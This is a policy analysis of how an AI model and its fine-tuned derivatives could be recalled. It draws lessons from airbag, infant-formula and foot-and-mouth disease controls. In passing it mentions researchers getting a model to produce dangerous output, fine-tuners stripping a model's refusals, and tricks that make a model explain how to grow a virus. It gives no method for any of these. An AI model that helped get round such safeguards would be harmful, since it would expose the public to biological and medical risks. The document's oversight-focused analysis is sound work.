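On the public evidence, the June order would probably have failed that test, because less capable models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. A model that gave working instructions for making a deadly virus might well meet it. The test would work worst for a danger that looks serious but hasn't been fully investigated, since officials might have to wait until it became imminent. A judge could be allowed to suspend a model for a few days on weaker evidence, and to require much stronger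 evidence before extending the suspension.

Existing powers and future EU duties differ most in whom they bind and whether anyone has to tell operators.

| Power or duty | Who decides | Evidence | Whom it binds | How to challenge it | Must operators be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The model's provider | Right to be heard before a fine; Court of Justice can change the fine | Article 93 doesn't require it |
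| EU interim order | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | The model's provider | EU courts | The interim rule doesn't require it |
| National order about a system (Article 79) | National authority | The system is dangerous and breaks the Act | Any relevant company, including deployers | Company's procedural rights; objections from other states or the Commission | Article 79 doesn't require it, unless the operator receives the order |
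| Provider's own duty for high-risk systems (Article 20, postponed) | The provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | The provider | No order to challenge | Yes, for distributors and, where applicable, deployers |
| US is-informed letter | Commerce Department | In June, a national-security risk, including diversion to military intelligence | The company that receives it | Federal lawsuit; no court ruled on the June letter | No; the letter is private |

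### Should fine-tuners have duties of their own?

A government could close part of the gap around Wren-Med by regulating fine-tuners directly. Williams and colleagues give arguments for and against this. One argument in favour is that a regulator could deal with a dangerous derivative itself instead of hoping that the original developer will. Clear duties would also help well-meaning fine-tuners, who may not know what to check. With even a simple registration rule, regulators would know who is modifying which models, and they could use the register as a contact list in a recall.

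However, there are many fine-tuners, and many of them are small. Compliance costs could drive start-ups out of the market and leave it to the largest companies. Others might ignore the rules because they can't afford to comply or don't expect to be caught. Fine-tuners may also be unable to find the faults they are responsible for, since they often know little about how the original model was trained. A group that unknowingly weakened Wren's safeguards could honestly report that it had found no problem.

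The alternative is to make Arden responsible for what others do with Wren. Arden could vet its fine-tuning customers, limit what they may change, and cut off those who break the rules. Williams and colleagues expect such duties to be necessary, but they admit that many would be impractical for open-weight models, and that developers might respond by forbidding useful modifications or monitoring customers too closely.

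They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on developers, and adding duties for fine-tuners if modified models cause enough harm. The fine-tuners' duties would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly and significantly alter its safeguards or have other reasons to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register, and then show that the risk had not risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

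This covers somebody who removes Wren's refusals on a single computer, whom the Commission's one-third test would probably miss. It would probably not cover the university group, because the group only meant to teach Wren about medicine. Williams and colleagues mention heavy computing use as one possible warning sign, perhaps at 10% of the amount that brings a model under regulation. If that amount were 10²⁵ calculations, the warning level would be 10²⁴, more than three times what the group used.

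That scope seems sensible for safety testing, but a recall needs a broader and much simpler registration requirement. Alibaba's Qwen family alone gained about 200 derivatives a day on Hugging Face in 2026, or 73,000 a year, and registering them at an hour each would take about 40 full-time officials. A form with only the parent model and a contact address could be processed automatically.

A government could also exempt hobbyists and put the duty on businesses that sell products containing a derivative. These businesses would have to know which model their product descends from, keep a contact address on file, and switch the model off when an authority ordered it. Criminals would ignore the rule, and some firms would identify the wrong original model because the records they rely on are incomplete. But the clinic software firm could probably work out in an afternoon that its tool came from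 Wren, and an authority that needed the tool switched off would know whom to contact.

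## What do product recalls show?

Even if an authority knew every business whose product contained Wren, it would still have to get them all to act. Car and food regulators have tried to do this for decades. Their most relevant cases are those where many companies used the same faulty part or ingredient in their products, as carmakers did with Takata's airbags and formula makers did with a contaminated oil.

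### Takata's airbags

Takata made inflators, the devices that fill an airbag in a crash. Some exploded too forcefully and sprayed metal at the people in the car. According to NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016), most of these explosions happened because heat and moisture had degraded the propellant over many years. An inflator that was safe when a carmaker fitted it could therefore become dangerous a decade later.

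The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, took charge of the recalls of Takata airbag inflators in November 2015. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015) explains that a law passed in 2000 lets the agency order faster repairs if it finds that slower repairs would risk death or serious injury, that more parts or repair shops would speed up the work, and that the manufacturers would otherwise take unreasonably long. The recalls then covered about 23 million inflators in vehicles from 12 carmakers, and eventually grew to 67 million inflators and 19 carmakers.

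The recall grew partly because tests had missed some dangerous inflators. In December 2015 a driver in South Carolina died when the driver-side inflator in a 2006 Ford Ranger ruptured. The truck's passenger-side inflator was already under recall, but the driver-side one was not, because none of that type had ruptured in a programme of 1,900 tests. Even if all 1,900 tests had been on that type, the absence of ruptures could not have ruled out a failure rate of about one in 630.

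There were too few replacement parts for every car, so NHTSA told carmakers to repair the most dangerous cars first. It sorted the cars into priority groups, four at first and later 12. The top group was generally cars from 2008 or earlier that had spent time in hot, humid places such as the Gulf Coast and had a faulty inflator on the driver's side or on both sides. Under the 2016 order, carmakers had to repair 15% of a group within three months of starting on it, 50% within nine months, and all of it within two and a half years.

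Some early repairs used new inflators of the same faulty design. This was a sensible stopgap, since a new inflator takes years to become dangerous, but carmakers later had to replace those too. Arden would do something similar if it moved operators to an earlier version of Wren with a milder form of the same fault. It should tell them at the start that they will have to move twice.

NHTSA also appointed an independent monitor, who collected data from the companies, looked for places with low repair rates and recommended better ways of reaching owners. In the monitor's own account, *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020) reports that many carmakers began by sending owners occasional letters, often only in English. NHTSA complained that some carmakers told customers the recall was not serious, and that some were reluctant to give the monitor information.

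All 12 carmakers with vehicles in the first three groups missed the deadline for repairing them, the end of 2017, according to NHTSA. IndustryWeek reported that more than 7 million of the nearly 20 million inflators due by then were still in cars. Progress across the whole recall was slow but substantial:

- In December 2016, carmakers had repaired 12.5 million of 46 million recalled inflators, or 27%, according to the US Department of Transportation.
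- In December 2018 they had replaced about two thirds of 50 million, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.
- In December 2020 the completion rate was 79% across the first ten groups, according to Buretta.

Cars with unrepaired Takata airbags are still dangerous. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* (February 2026) puts the US death toll at 28 and tells owners of about 225,000 unrepaired Fiat Chrysler vehicles not to drive them. Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026) reports that more than 5 million vehicles of all makes still have the defective airbags.

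Once about 60% of the vehicles in a recall had been repaired, the main difficulty was finding the remaining owners. Buretta found that registration records were by then wrong for about half of the unrepaired vehicles. For older cars, 20% to 30% of the records changed every year. Who sent the warning also mattered. According to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls*, when one carmaker wrote to owners jointly with an insurance company, the letters produced 17 times as many repairs as its usual letters would have.

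Arden's list of operators would go out of date too, as staff leave and companies are sold. Arden could test the list twice a year by asking every contact to reply. An operator that ignored Arden's emails might pay more attention to its cloud host or its insurer.

### A toxin in infant formula

The infant-formula recalls of early 2026 began with arachidonic acid (ARA) oil, a fat that manufacturers add to formula. The oil contained cereulide, a bacterial toxin that causes vomiting. *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (ECDC and EFSA, 2026), a report by the EU's disease-control and food-safety agencies, traces the oil from one Chinese producer to eight food companies. The report doesn't name the companies, but Iraola Iribarren (2026) reports that Nestlé, Danone and Lactalis recalled formula. Nestlé evidently acted first, because the campaign group foodwatch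 (2026) says the contamination at first seemed to affect only Nestlé's products.

That company found the toxin at its Dutch plant in late November 2025, in formula it had not yet sold, and traced it to the oil. It told the authorities and its other factories, then recalled 25 batches from 15 European markets on December 10. Most of the other companies took at least another month to issue recalls.

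| Company | Authorities reported its recall | Days after the first recall | How the contaminated oil reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Company B | January 9 | 30 | Through a Dutch producer, which had bought it from a German supplier |
| Swiss Company C | January 15 | 36 | From the German supplier |
| French Company D | January 21 | 42 | In an oil mix from the Dutch producer |
| French Company E | January 23 | 44 | Route not given; its own tests found the toxin |
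| French Companies G and H | January 27 | 48 | G bought from the German supplier and made formula for H |

Some of these companies may have acted a few days before the authorities reported it. The German supplier had warned its four customers when it learned of the contamination. One customer, the Dutch producer, had already blended the oil into a mix and sold it, so the warning also had to reach the buyers of that mix. Company E's Irish factory had put the oil into a base powder that factories in other countries used in their own products. Wren-Med spread in much the same way, with each party changing what it received before passing it on.

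The French agriculture ministry told Euronews (2026) that from late December every formula maker in the world that used this producer's oil had to assess the risk to its own products. This requirement could reach companies that no supplier had warned, if they knew where their oil came from.

Seven weeks is a long time when babies are drinking the product, although most of the reported illnesses were mild. But the toxin went unnoticed for more than a year. Later tests of stored samples found it in oil delivered in October 2024.

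The companies also lacked an agreed safety limit, as FoodNavigator's *From regulatory gaps to litigation* (2026) points out. When the EU's food-safety agency published an assessment on February 2, the Dutch plant recalled further batches, including some that had passed its tests in December. A recall of Wren's derivatives could drag on for the same reason. If Arden warns that Wren sometimes gives dangerous drug advice but doesn't define an acceptable error rate, each operator will choose its own, and some will have to withdraw their products later. Arden should publish a test and a pass mark with the warning, even if it has to tighten the mark afterwards.

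### One step back, one step forward

EU Regulation 178/2002 requires each food business to be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies. No company has to know the whole chain. An investigator can start at any company and trace the chain in either direction by asking each one for the next name.

The rule suits hosted models well. The news about Fable 5 passed from Anthropic to AWS to the reseller APIYI, and each company only had to know whom it supplied.

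For downloaded weights, only half of the rule works. The university group knows that it got Wren from Arden, but Arden does not know that the group exists. Investigators could therefore trace Wren-Med back to Arden but could not find Wren-Med by starting from Arden. An authority would have to do what the French ministry described and tell every business to check its own products.

Even that might not reach the clinic software firm, which may never have heard of Wren. Tracing its model one step back would lead the firm only to the hobbyist who compressed it. The model file would need to come with a lineage record naming every earlier model. Food law also applies to businesses with premises that inspectors can visit, but the people who modify AI models range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world, as Williams and colleagues point out. A tracing rule for AI would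 probably work for companies that sell products and for the large hosting platforms, but not for hobbyists.

### Recall classes and depth

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each recall into one of three classes. A recall is Class I if the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It is Class II if the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm. It is Class III if the product is unlikely to harm anyone.

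Recalls also vary in depth, meaning how far down the distribution chain they extend. A recall may stop at wholesalers, continue to shops, or reach consumers. According to the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), the depth depends on how hazardous the product is and how widely it has spread.

The classes would help operators decide how quickly to act, but Arden shouldn't give all of Wren a single class. If Wren sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, the fault is Class I in Calder's medication tool and Class III in its chatbot for visiting hours. NHTSA sorted Takata's inflators in a similar way, by the car's age, the local climate and the seat. Sorting by what each product is used for doesn't work when attackers can exploit the fault, because they can use whichever product is easiest to reach. If a trick makes Wren explain how to grow a virus, every product that lets strangers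 type freely to Wren belongs in Class I.

Once Arden blocks a hosted model like Wren, it stops for everyone, so the depth of the recall affects only who gets a warning. Operators always need one, and end users need one when Wren's earlier output could still hurt them. A company can still check software that Wren wrote last month, whereas nobody can take back formula that a baby has already drunk. If Wren had been adding security holes to that software, Arden should tell its operators, and they should tell their own customers. AFDO's *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025), a guide for food and drug officials, calls this second round of notices a "sub-recall".

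### Checking that recipients acted

A company that sends out recall notices still has to check whether recipients acted on them. The FDA calls this an effectiveness check, and its *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* gives the purpose as verifying that all known recipients got the notice and took appropriate action. Under the rules reproduced by LegalFix, the recalling company normally does the checking, by visit, phone or letter. FindLaw's *§ 21.7.42 Recall strategy* lists five levels of check, from contacting every recipient to contacting none.

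Suppose Arden has licensed Wren's weights to 400 operators that run the model on their own machines. If Arden tells them all to stop and 8% don't, 32 operators are still running it.

| Level | Share to contact | Operators contacted | Non-compliers found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 400 | 32 | 0% |
| B | More than 10%, less than 100% | 100, if Arden chooses 25% | 8 | Under 0.01% |
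| C | 10% | 40 | 3.2 | 3% |
| D | 2% | 8 | 0.6 | 51% |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 100% |

These figures assume that Arden picks operators at random and that each check gives the right answer. At Level C, the first operator it calls has a 368 in 400 chance of having complied. If that one has, the next has a 367 in 399 chance, and so on. Multiplying all 40 fractions gives about a 3% chance that every operator called has complied, so the calls would almost certainly find at least one that hasn't.

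Arden would learn much less from checking 40 operators about how many hadn't complied. If it found three non-compliers among the 40, its best estimate would be 30 in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 80. It would also know the names of only those three. On average, 29 other operators would still be running Wren.

A full check would identify all 32. At half an hour per operator, it would take 200 hours, or a week's work for five people, compared with 20 hours for the 10% check. The extra time is well worth it for a Class I fault. Sampling makes more sense for a minor fault, or for a company that supplies tens of thousands of shops.

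Arden could also start with the operators that never replied. FDA status reports already include the number of non-responders, according to CustomsMobile. Suppose 340 operators answer the notice and 60 don't, and that 24 of the 32 operators that haven't complied are among those 60. Arden would find all 24 by calling the 60 that didn't answer, but only about five by calling 60 operators at random. It should still sample those that replied, because some may have said yes but done nothing.

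A phone call establishes only what the operator says, so the riskiest cases also need logs or an audit. The regulator should make some checks of its own, since Arden may not want to press its largest customers. After a recall of infant formula linked to botulism, the FDA and its state and local partners made more than 4,000 checks in shops. The agency presented the results in a letter to the food industry, under a heading about recall failures and "systemic deficiencies".

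The check would also miss anyone who got Wren from one of the 400 operators. If each operator had passed a copy to two partners, the check would miss 800 more companies, and Arden would need the operators to repeat it with their own customers.

### Where the comparison fails

A carmaker knows how many inflators it fitted, so it can calculate what share it has replaced. Each replacement also removes a faulty part for good, provided nobody resells it. NHTSA made carmakers explain how they would keep recalled inflators off sites such as eBay. Copies of Wren are free and nobody can count them, so Arden can report how many known holders have confirmed that they stopped, but not a completion rate. Time doesn't help much either, because a model file can last as long as somebody stores it, whereas formula expires and old cars are eventually scrapped.

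The comparison with car recalls overstates how hard it is to withdraw a hosted model. NHTSA can't force drivers to have their cars repaired, and each driver has to visit a dealer. Arden and its cloud host can stop Wren without help from the people using it. But a driver with a recalled airbag can usually keep driving until a new part arrives, whereas Calder loses its medication tool as soon as Wren stops. For a hosted model, the effort that carmakers put into finding owners should go into warning operators and making sure they have a fallback.

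Faults in a model can also be harder to identify. Cereulide is harmful in any product that contains enough of it, but Wren's fault might appear only in long conversations, in one language or after a particular trick, so an operator could truthfully report that its own product had never failed. Takata's inflators are a better comparison, because they became dangerous only under some conditions and 1,900 tests failed to reveal the danger in one type. But even among inflators of the same type and age, most would never rupture. Identical copies of Wren all have the same weakness, so once somebody publishes a trick that works on one, it will probably work on every copy with the same settings.

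### Do low completion rates make recalls a bad model?

Millions of Takata's airbags are still on the road more than a decade after the recalls began. Ordinary car recalls have even lower completion rates. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), carmakers repaired an average of 65.8% of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. If a regulator can't get many owners to accept a free repair that could save their lives, it may seem hopeless to expect operators to delete a model they find useful.

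The average combines very different completion rates for new and old cars. Owners of cars up to three years old complete about 87% of recalls, because they still visit the dealer and the dealer knows how to reach them. The rate is lower for older cars, which change hands and are repaired elsewhere. An operator that pays Arden every month is like the owner of a new car, but the clinic software firm is more like the fourth owner of an old one, so Arden should expect to reach far fewer firms like it.

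Greater efforts to reach owners also seem to raise the completion rate. Buretta reports that recalls of older cars typically stall at about 60% without a broad outreach campaign, and that after 18 months the Takata recalls were 120% to 200% ahead of other recalls of similarly aged cars. Buretta was assessing a programme that the monitor had helped to run, and the deaths and publicity must have persuaded some owners by themselves. But the gap is so large that better contact data and more persistent outreach probably explain part of it.

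Completion rates can also understate how much a recall has achieved. NHTSA notes that up to 30% of the vehicles in the Takata recalls counted as unreachable, for reasons such as scrapping, theft and export. A scrapped car no longer endangers anyone, though an exported one still does. Similarly, some of the people who never answer Arden will have deleted Wren long ago.

How much a partial recall helps depends on the danger. If Wren makes mistakes about drugs, each clinic that stops using it protects its own patients, so a recall that reaches 79% of clinics prevents most of the harm, and more if Arden starts with the busiest. If somebody might use Wren to make a virus, reaching 79% of the copies achieves very little, because an attacker needs only one. The sceptic is right about that case. Delisting Wren would still prevent some new downloads, but Arden should not tell the public that the recall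 had contained the danger.

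## What do animal-disease controls show?

A cow with foot-and-mouth disease can infect its herd and the farm next door while officials are still looking for it, so governments have learned to restrict farms before they know how far the disease has spread. New derivatives of Wren would also keep appearing during a recall, unlike defective airbags, which can stay dangerous for years but don't multiply. The veterinary rules are therefore worth comparing with a recall of Wren, although the two differ in some important ways.

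### From a sick cow to reopened markets

Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral disease of cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and other cloven-hoofed animals that causes fever and mouth sores and sharply reduces milk production. Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020) explain in *Parallels, differences and lessons* that the disease is constantly present in much of Africa and Asia, while Europe and most of the Americas are normally free of it. Disease-free status is very important for trade because importers restrict animals, meat and milk from countries that lose it.

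The response starts when a farmer or vet reports sick animals and a laboratory tests them. Officials don't wait for the result before acting. Under the international rules in WOAH's *Infection with foot and mouth disease virus* (2024), a country that wants to limit the damage to its trade must stop movements at a suspected farm at once, and tighten the controls when the laboratory confirms the disease. (WOAH is the World Organisation for Animal Health.)

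Investigators then trace contacts forwards, to find where the farm's animals, vehicles and products went, and backwards, to find where the infection came from. Meanwhile, officials kill the susceptible animals on the infected farm, dispose of the carcasses and disinfect the site, a policy called "stamping out". The owner normally receives compensation.

In the EU, officials must also immediately draw two zones around the farm. In the inner protection zone, official vets visit the other farms, and moving animals or most animal products is forbidden without an exemption. The outer surveillance zone has somewhat lighter rules. *Minimum radius of protection and surveillance zones* (2019), an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/687* (2019), sets the distances, and another annex sets the minimum duration.

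| Rule for foot-and-mouth disease | Distance or period |
|---|---|
| EU protection zone | At least 3 km around the infected farm |
| EU surveillance zone | At least 10 km around it |
| Measures in the protection zone | At least 15 days, then 15 more under surveillance measures |
| WOAH free status, without vaccination | 3 months after disposal of the last animal killed |
| WOAH free status, if the country vaccinates and then slaughters all vaccinated animals | 3 months after the last disposal or slaughter |
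| WOAH free status, if vaccinated animals stay alive | 6 months after the last disposal or vaccination; 3 with strong enough evidence |

A circle with a 3 km radius covers about 28 square kilometres and one with a 10 km radius about 314, so a single infected farm can lead to restrictions on hundreds of others. An amendment, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/322* (2026), lets authorities adapt the zones more freely. It also clarifies that the restrictions normally last until the infected farm has been disinfected.

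The waiting periods in the table apply to a country that did not vaccinate before the outbreak. Besides waiting, the country must look for remaining infection and send WOAH the evidence.

A country can get most of its territory back into trade sooner by setting up a containment zone around all the linked outbreaks. *Recovery of official FMD-free status* (Popovic, 2025) describes one version, in which officials must find no new case in the zone for 28 days after disposing of the last one. That is twice the 14-day incubation period WOAH uses. If the disease then reappears in the zone, the whole country loses its disease-free status again.

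### Britain in 2001

Inspectors suspected foot-and-mouth disease at a slaughterhouse in Essex on February 19, 2001, and officials confirmed it the next day. The government banned livestock movements nationwide late in the afternoon of February 23, three days after the confirmation.

The disease had already spread to at least 57 farms before anyone confirmed the first case, whereas the government had based its emergency plan on a likely outbreak of ten. According to Sumption and colleagues, as few as 16 infected sheep went to a market in Hexham, in northern England. Traders resold nine of them at Longtown days later, and the disease spread from these sales to about 79 farms around the country. An official inquiry estimated that banning animal movements on February 20 would have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller. The government later promised to ban movements as soon as it confirmed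 a first case, according to Hansard (2002), the record of debates in Parliament.

Tracing worked better across borders. When Britain confirmed its outbreak, other EU countries began finding and checking animals they had received in the previous weeks. Ireland, France and the Netherlands still had outbreaks, but Sumption and colleagues credit the tracing with greatly reducing the epidemic in Europe.

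By the end of September, officials had killed more than four million animals to control the disease. They killed another two million for welfare reasons, because farmers could not move animals that were running out of space and grass. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) puts the cost at more than £3 billion for the public sector and £5 billion for the private sector. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) gives a much higher figure of about ten million animals killed. The official count leaves out an unknown number of young animals, which may explain part of the difference.

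Officials were also slow to cull infected herds. Tao, Probert and colleagues (2021), in *Causes of delayed outbreak responses and their impacts on epidemic spread*, found that before the epidemic peaked in late March, culls finished an average of 2.67 days after an infected farm reported the disease. After the government set a 24-hour target on April 1, the average fell to 1.46 days. One farm waited more than 40 days.

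Tao and colleagues then simulated epidemics with different delays. When officials always culled infected farms within 24 hours and their dangerous contacts within 48, about 59% as many animals and farms were lost as in the worst scenario. The researchers did not refit their model to recreate 2001, so the result is evidence that delay matters but not an estimate of how many British animals a faster response would have saved. Delays can also cause further delays. From April on, every ten infected farms waiting for a cull reduced the daily rate of culling by about 12%, and each farm that waited had longer to infect others.

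### The healthy herds next door

In the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, most of the farms where officials culled animals had no confirmed infection. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) reports culls on 2,026 infected farms and 250 suspected ones, and precautionary culls on 8,570 others. Many of the 8,570 were next to an infected farm, and from March 27 the government's policy was to cull the animals on such farms automatically.

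Mathematical modelling strongly influenced the policy. The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease* reported that in April 2001 a team at Imperial College London recommended killing sick animals within 24 hours and then culling those on surrounding farms. Animals can pass on the virus before they look ill, so waiting for symptoms on neighbouring farms gives it time to spread. Culling a healthy herd can also help, because it leaves fewer animals for the virus to infect.

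Tildesley and colleagues tested this reasoning by rerunning the epidemic in a computer model with different policies:

| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms losing livestock, on average | Average length of epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Cull none | 13,145 | 346 days |
| Cull some, choosing those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 days |
| Cull some, choosing at random | 10,413 | 208 days |
| Cull all | 9,223 | 195 days |
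| Cull every farm within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 days |

In the real epidemic, 10,598 farms lost livestock in 220 days. On these figures, culling livestock on every neighbouring farm would have saved about 4,000 farms compared with culling on none, although the ranges of results for the two policies overlapped. Poor choices of which neighbouring farms to cull probably led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 farms, because officials tended to pick small sheep farms when cattle farms were at higher risk.

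The benefit also depended on where the outbreak started. In Devon, which has a lot of livestock, culling neighbouring farms reduced the average loss from 1,029 farms to 469. In Surrey, which has much less, it raised the average loss from 30 to 32.

Veterinary critics reject the models behind the policy. In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) argue that the movement ban and the culling of infected herds had brought the spread under control seven days before the automatic culls began. In their view, the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, wrong livestock numbers and highly improbable assumptions about how animals pass on the virus. They also point to a separate cull of sheep within 3 km of infected farms, where blood tests on the culled animals found infection in only one flock. Kitching and colleagues complain that nobody had validated the models before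 the government acted on them.

The dates support the critics' account of what turned the epidemic around. Daily cases peaked on March 30, three days after the automatic culls became policy, and many of the animals behind those cases must have caught the virus earlier. But the epidemic lasted another six months, and the culls could still have saved farms during that time. The model is weaker evidence for this than its precise figures suggest. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that a leading model reproduced the regional pattern well but identified only about 12% of the individual farms that became infected. That may be good enough for comparing national policies, but it is a poor basis for deciding to cull a particular healthy herd.

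Farmers could challenge the culls in court, but this was slow. Sumption and colleagues say automatic culling declined significantly only after the High Court spared a pig called Grunty on June 21, almost three months after the policy began.

### Europe since 2025

Foot-and-mouth disease returned to the EU in January 2025 after nearly 14 years, in a herd of water buffalo outside Berlin. It appeared in Hungary and Slovakia two months later, and in Cyprus and on the Greek island of Lesbos by early 2026. Vet Candy's *Europe Had FMD for the First Time in 14 Years* (2026) reports that authorities had culled nearly 100,000 animals by June 2026, and that several outbreaks came from separate introductions of the virus. Dividing countries into zones let farms outside the affected zones keep trading.

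Germany's recovery from foot-and-mouth disease shows how the zones are meant to work. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/87* (2025) set zones of 3 km and 10 km around the infected herd until February 11. WOAH restored disease-free status to the area outside the containment zone in March and to the whole country in April, according to 3tres3's *Germany is declared free of foot-and-mouth disease by WOAH* (2025).

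Hungary and Slovakia chose suppressive vaccination, in which vets vaccinate animals to slow the virus and then slaughter them. Cyprus chose protective vaccination, which is meant to keep the animals alive. The WOAH rules give governments a reason to prefer slaughter, because leaving vaccinated animals alive can extend the wait for disease-free status from three months to six. Speakers at a European Parliament event covered by The Brussels Times' *Animal health* said healthy and vaccinated animals are killed partly because trade rules often exclude meat from vaccinated herds. The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe wants governments to rely more on vaccination and avoid mass killing where possible.

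The same rules can discourage early vaccination. The virus reached the Turkish Cypriot north of Cyprus in late 2025, but the government in the south did not vaccinate. A senior government vet explained in Cyprus Mail's *13,000 animals to be culled as EU experts head to Cyprus* (2026) that a country free of the disease doesn't vaccinate. The first case in the south appeared on February 20, 2026, and the government asked for vaccines three days later. By then it was planning to kill about 13,000 of the island's half a million livestock.

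AP's *Cyprus plans mass livestock vaccination to halt spread of foot-and-mouth disease* (2026) reports that vets started with farms within 3 km of the outbreak. Their first 10,000 doses came from the north, which returned part of a supply it had received earlier. The outbreak continued into early June, when the authorities killed 6,500 more animals and were expecting another delivery of vaccine, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Θανατώθηκαν 6,5 χιλ. ζώα, ενώ την Κυριακή παραλαμβάνονται εμβόλια κατά αφθώδους*. The continued outbreak doesn't prove that vaccination failed, since the virus might have spread much further without it.

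### Four farms behind one fence

Officials can sometimes spare most of the animals at an infected site. In *Strict Biosecurity and Epidemiological Segmentation Enable Partial Culling*, Oettler, Stumpf and colleagues describe a February 2021 bird flu outbreak at a German site with about 180,000 chickens. EU rules normally require culling every bird at an infected site, but allow an exception for groups of animals that don't share the same risk of exposure.

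The site had four identical farms, each with five barns. Each farm had its own fence, manager, equipment and entrance building, where anyone going in had to shower and change clothes. Staff could not enter one another's farms or keep poultry at home. Lorries collecting dead birds stayed outside the inner fences.

Deaths began to rise in one barn of the fourth farm on February 3. The vet first suspected a bacterial or parasitic disease and started antibiotics, so the bird flu test didn't come back positive until February 8. By then more than 600 birds a day were dying in that barn. Officials culled the fourth farm and kept testing the other three, which stayed negative. About 138,000 birds, or 75% of the total, survived.

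The company had separated the farms before the outbreak, so inspectors could check whether the separation was real. Putting up fences on February 8 could not have achieved the same result. One success doesn't show how often such separation holds, and the farms still shared a main gate, an access road and a supervisor, so the repeated tests were essential.

### What carries over to Wren

Sumption and colleagues compare foot-and-mouth disease with COVID-19 because governments restricted movement to control both. None of these veterinary works is about AI, so the parallels with Wren that follow are proposals, and experience on farms can't show that they would work.

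The movement ban is the most useful parallel. As soon as a tester reports a serious fault in Wren, Arden could stop accepting new customers, starting new fine-tuning jobs and offering the weights for download. Hugging Face could hold back new uploads that name Wren as their parent. Existing products would keep running while Arden checked the report, so Calder's pharmacists would lose nothing if the report proved wrong. If Wren were as popular as Alibaba's Qwen, which gained about 200 derivatives a day, waiting three days, as Britain did, would add about 600 derivatives to trace.

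Such a pause has few drawbacks and is easy to reverse, but it wouldn't stop people who already have the weights from fine-tuning or sharing them privately. If people were already using Wren to make a virus, a pause would not be enough, and Arden should shut down its own service without waiting.

Lineage records would serve the same purpose as livestock records. Tracing what Wren was built from could matter as much as finding its derivatives, because if the fault came from training data that Arden had bought, other developers may have trained their models on it too.

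When the danger comes from malicious users, Arden could keep Wren running for a few isolated operators. The German chicken farms suggest what that would require. Suppose Calder's medication tool has a few dozen known users, its own access key and no connection to the public chatbot. Someone would need to have inspected this separation before the incident and checked for forgotten backup connections. Calder would also have to accept repeated checks during the incident. Even this tool is less isolated than it looks, because patients' notes can contain text from outside the hospital.

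Isolation wouldn't help if Wren itself confused two drugs, just as fences wouldn't have helped if all four chicken farms had received infected chicks.

A filter is roughly like a vaccine, since it can let an operator keep using a model that would otherwise be dangerous. Both make it harder to prove that the original problem is gone. Vaccinated animals have antibodies whether or not they ever caught the virus, so WOAH requires a blood survey for particular antibodies that indicate infection. Similarly, an inspector would have to test the model with the filter off to find out whether Wren's weights still have the fault.

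### Paying people to report

A farmer who reports a sick cow may lose the whole herd. Compensation makes hiding the disease less tempting. Sumption and colleagues warn more generally that punishing people who report outbreaks discourages reporting. In 2001 the British government paid about £1.4 billion for culled animals, according to the National Audit Office (2005).

An operator that finds a fault in Wren faces a similar choice. Suppose the clinic software firm would lose €100,000 by reporting the fault and taking its note-taking tool offline. If it keeps quiet, it has a 20% chance of getting caught and paying a €300,000 fine, so silence costs it €60,000 on average. A firm that cared only about money would say nothing. If a public or industry fund paid €50,000 towards the losses of any operator that reported promptly, reporting would cost the firm €50,000, which is less than the average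 cost of silence. A €600,000 fine would also work, but it might bankrupt a small firm that had merely been slow to understand the problem.

Compensation can easily be too generous. The Independent's *Farm disease errors could cost UK £600m* reported that 59 farmers received more than £1 million each in 2001, and that one got £50,000 for a single ram. An operator that expected generous payment might not test its product or prepare a fallback. It seems better to cover only part of the loss, and only for operators that kept basic records and didn't cause the fault.

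The British payments also did not reach many of those who lost money. Tourism suffered the largest financial losses, but the government provided only £39 million for business recovery. An AI fund would face the same problem if a withdrawal hurt companies that had never dealt with Arden, such as the clinics that rely on the software firm's tool.

Arden itself should not receive compensation for a fault it caused, but it would often be the first to know about the fault. A regulator could instead reduce the penalty for a developer that reports a fault early.

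### How weights differ from livestock

Foot-and-mouth virus needs living animals to persist, so officials can eradicate it by removing infected herds and protecting the rest. An AI model's weights, by contrast, persist even if nobody runs them.

It is much harder to prove that a model recall has finished than to prove that an animal-disease outbreak has ended. Britain tested 3.5 million blood samples in the summer and autumn of 2001 and regained its foot-and-mouth-free status in January 2002. The tests and waiting periods were convincing because infected animals usually become ill or develop antibodies within a fairly predictable time. A stored model can go undetected indefinitely. If nobody reports a copy of Wren for three months, the copies may be gone or their owners may not be using them, and waiting longer would not settle which.

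A fault in a model also doesn't spread by contact. Another developer's model can run on the next server without acquiring Wren's fault, so being nearby is no reason to withdraw it. The closest equivalent of a neighbouring farm is a model with a shared origin, such as a derivative or a model trained on Wren's answers. Investigators can test even that model for the fault without destroying it.

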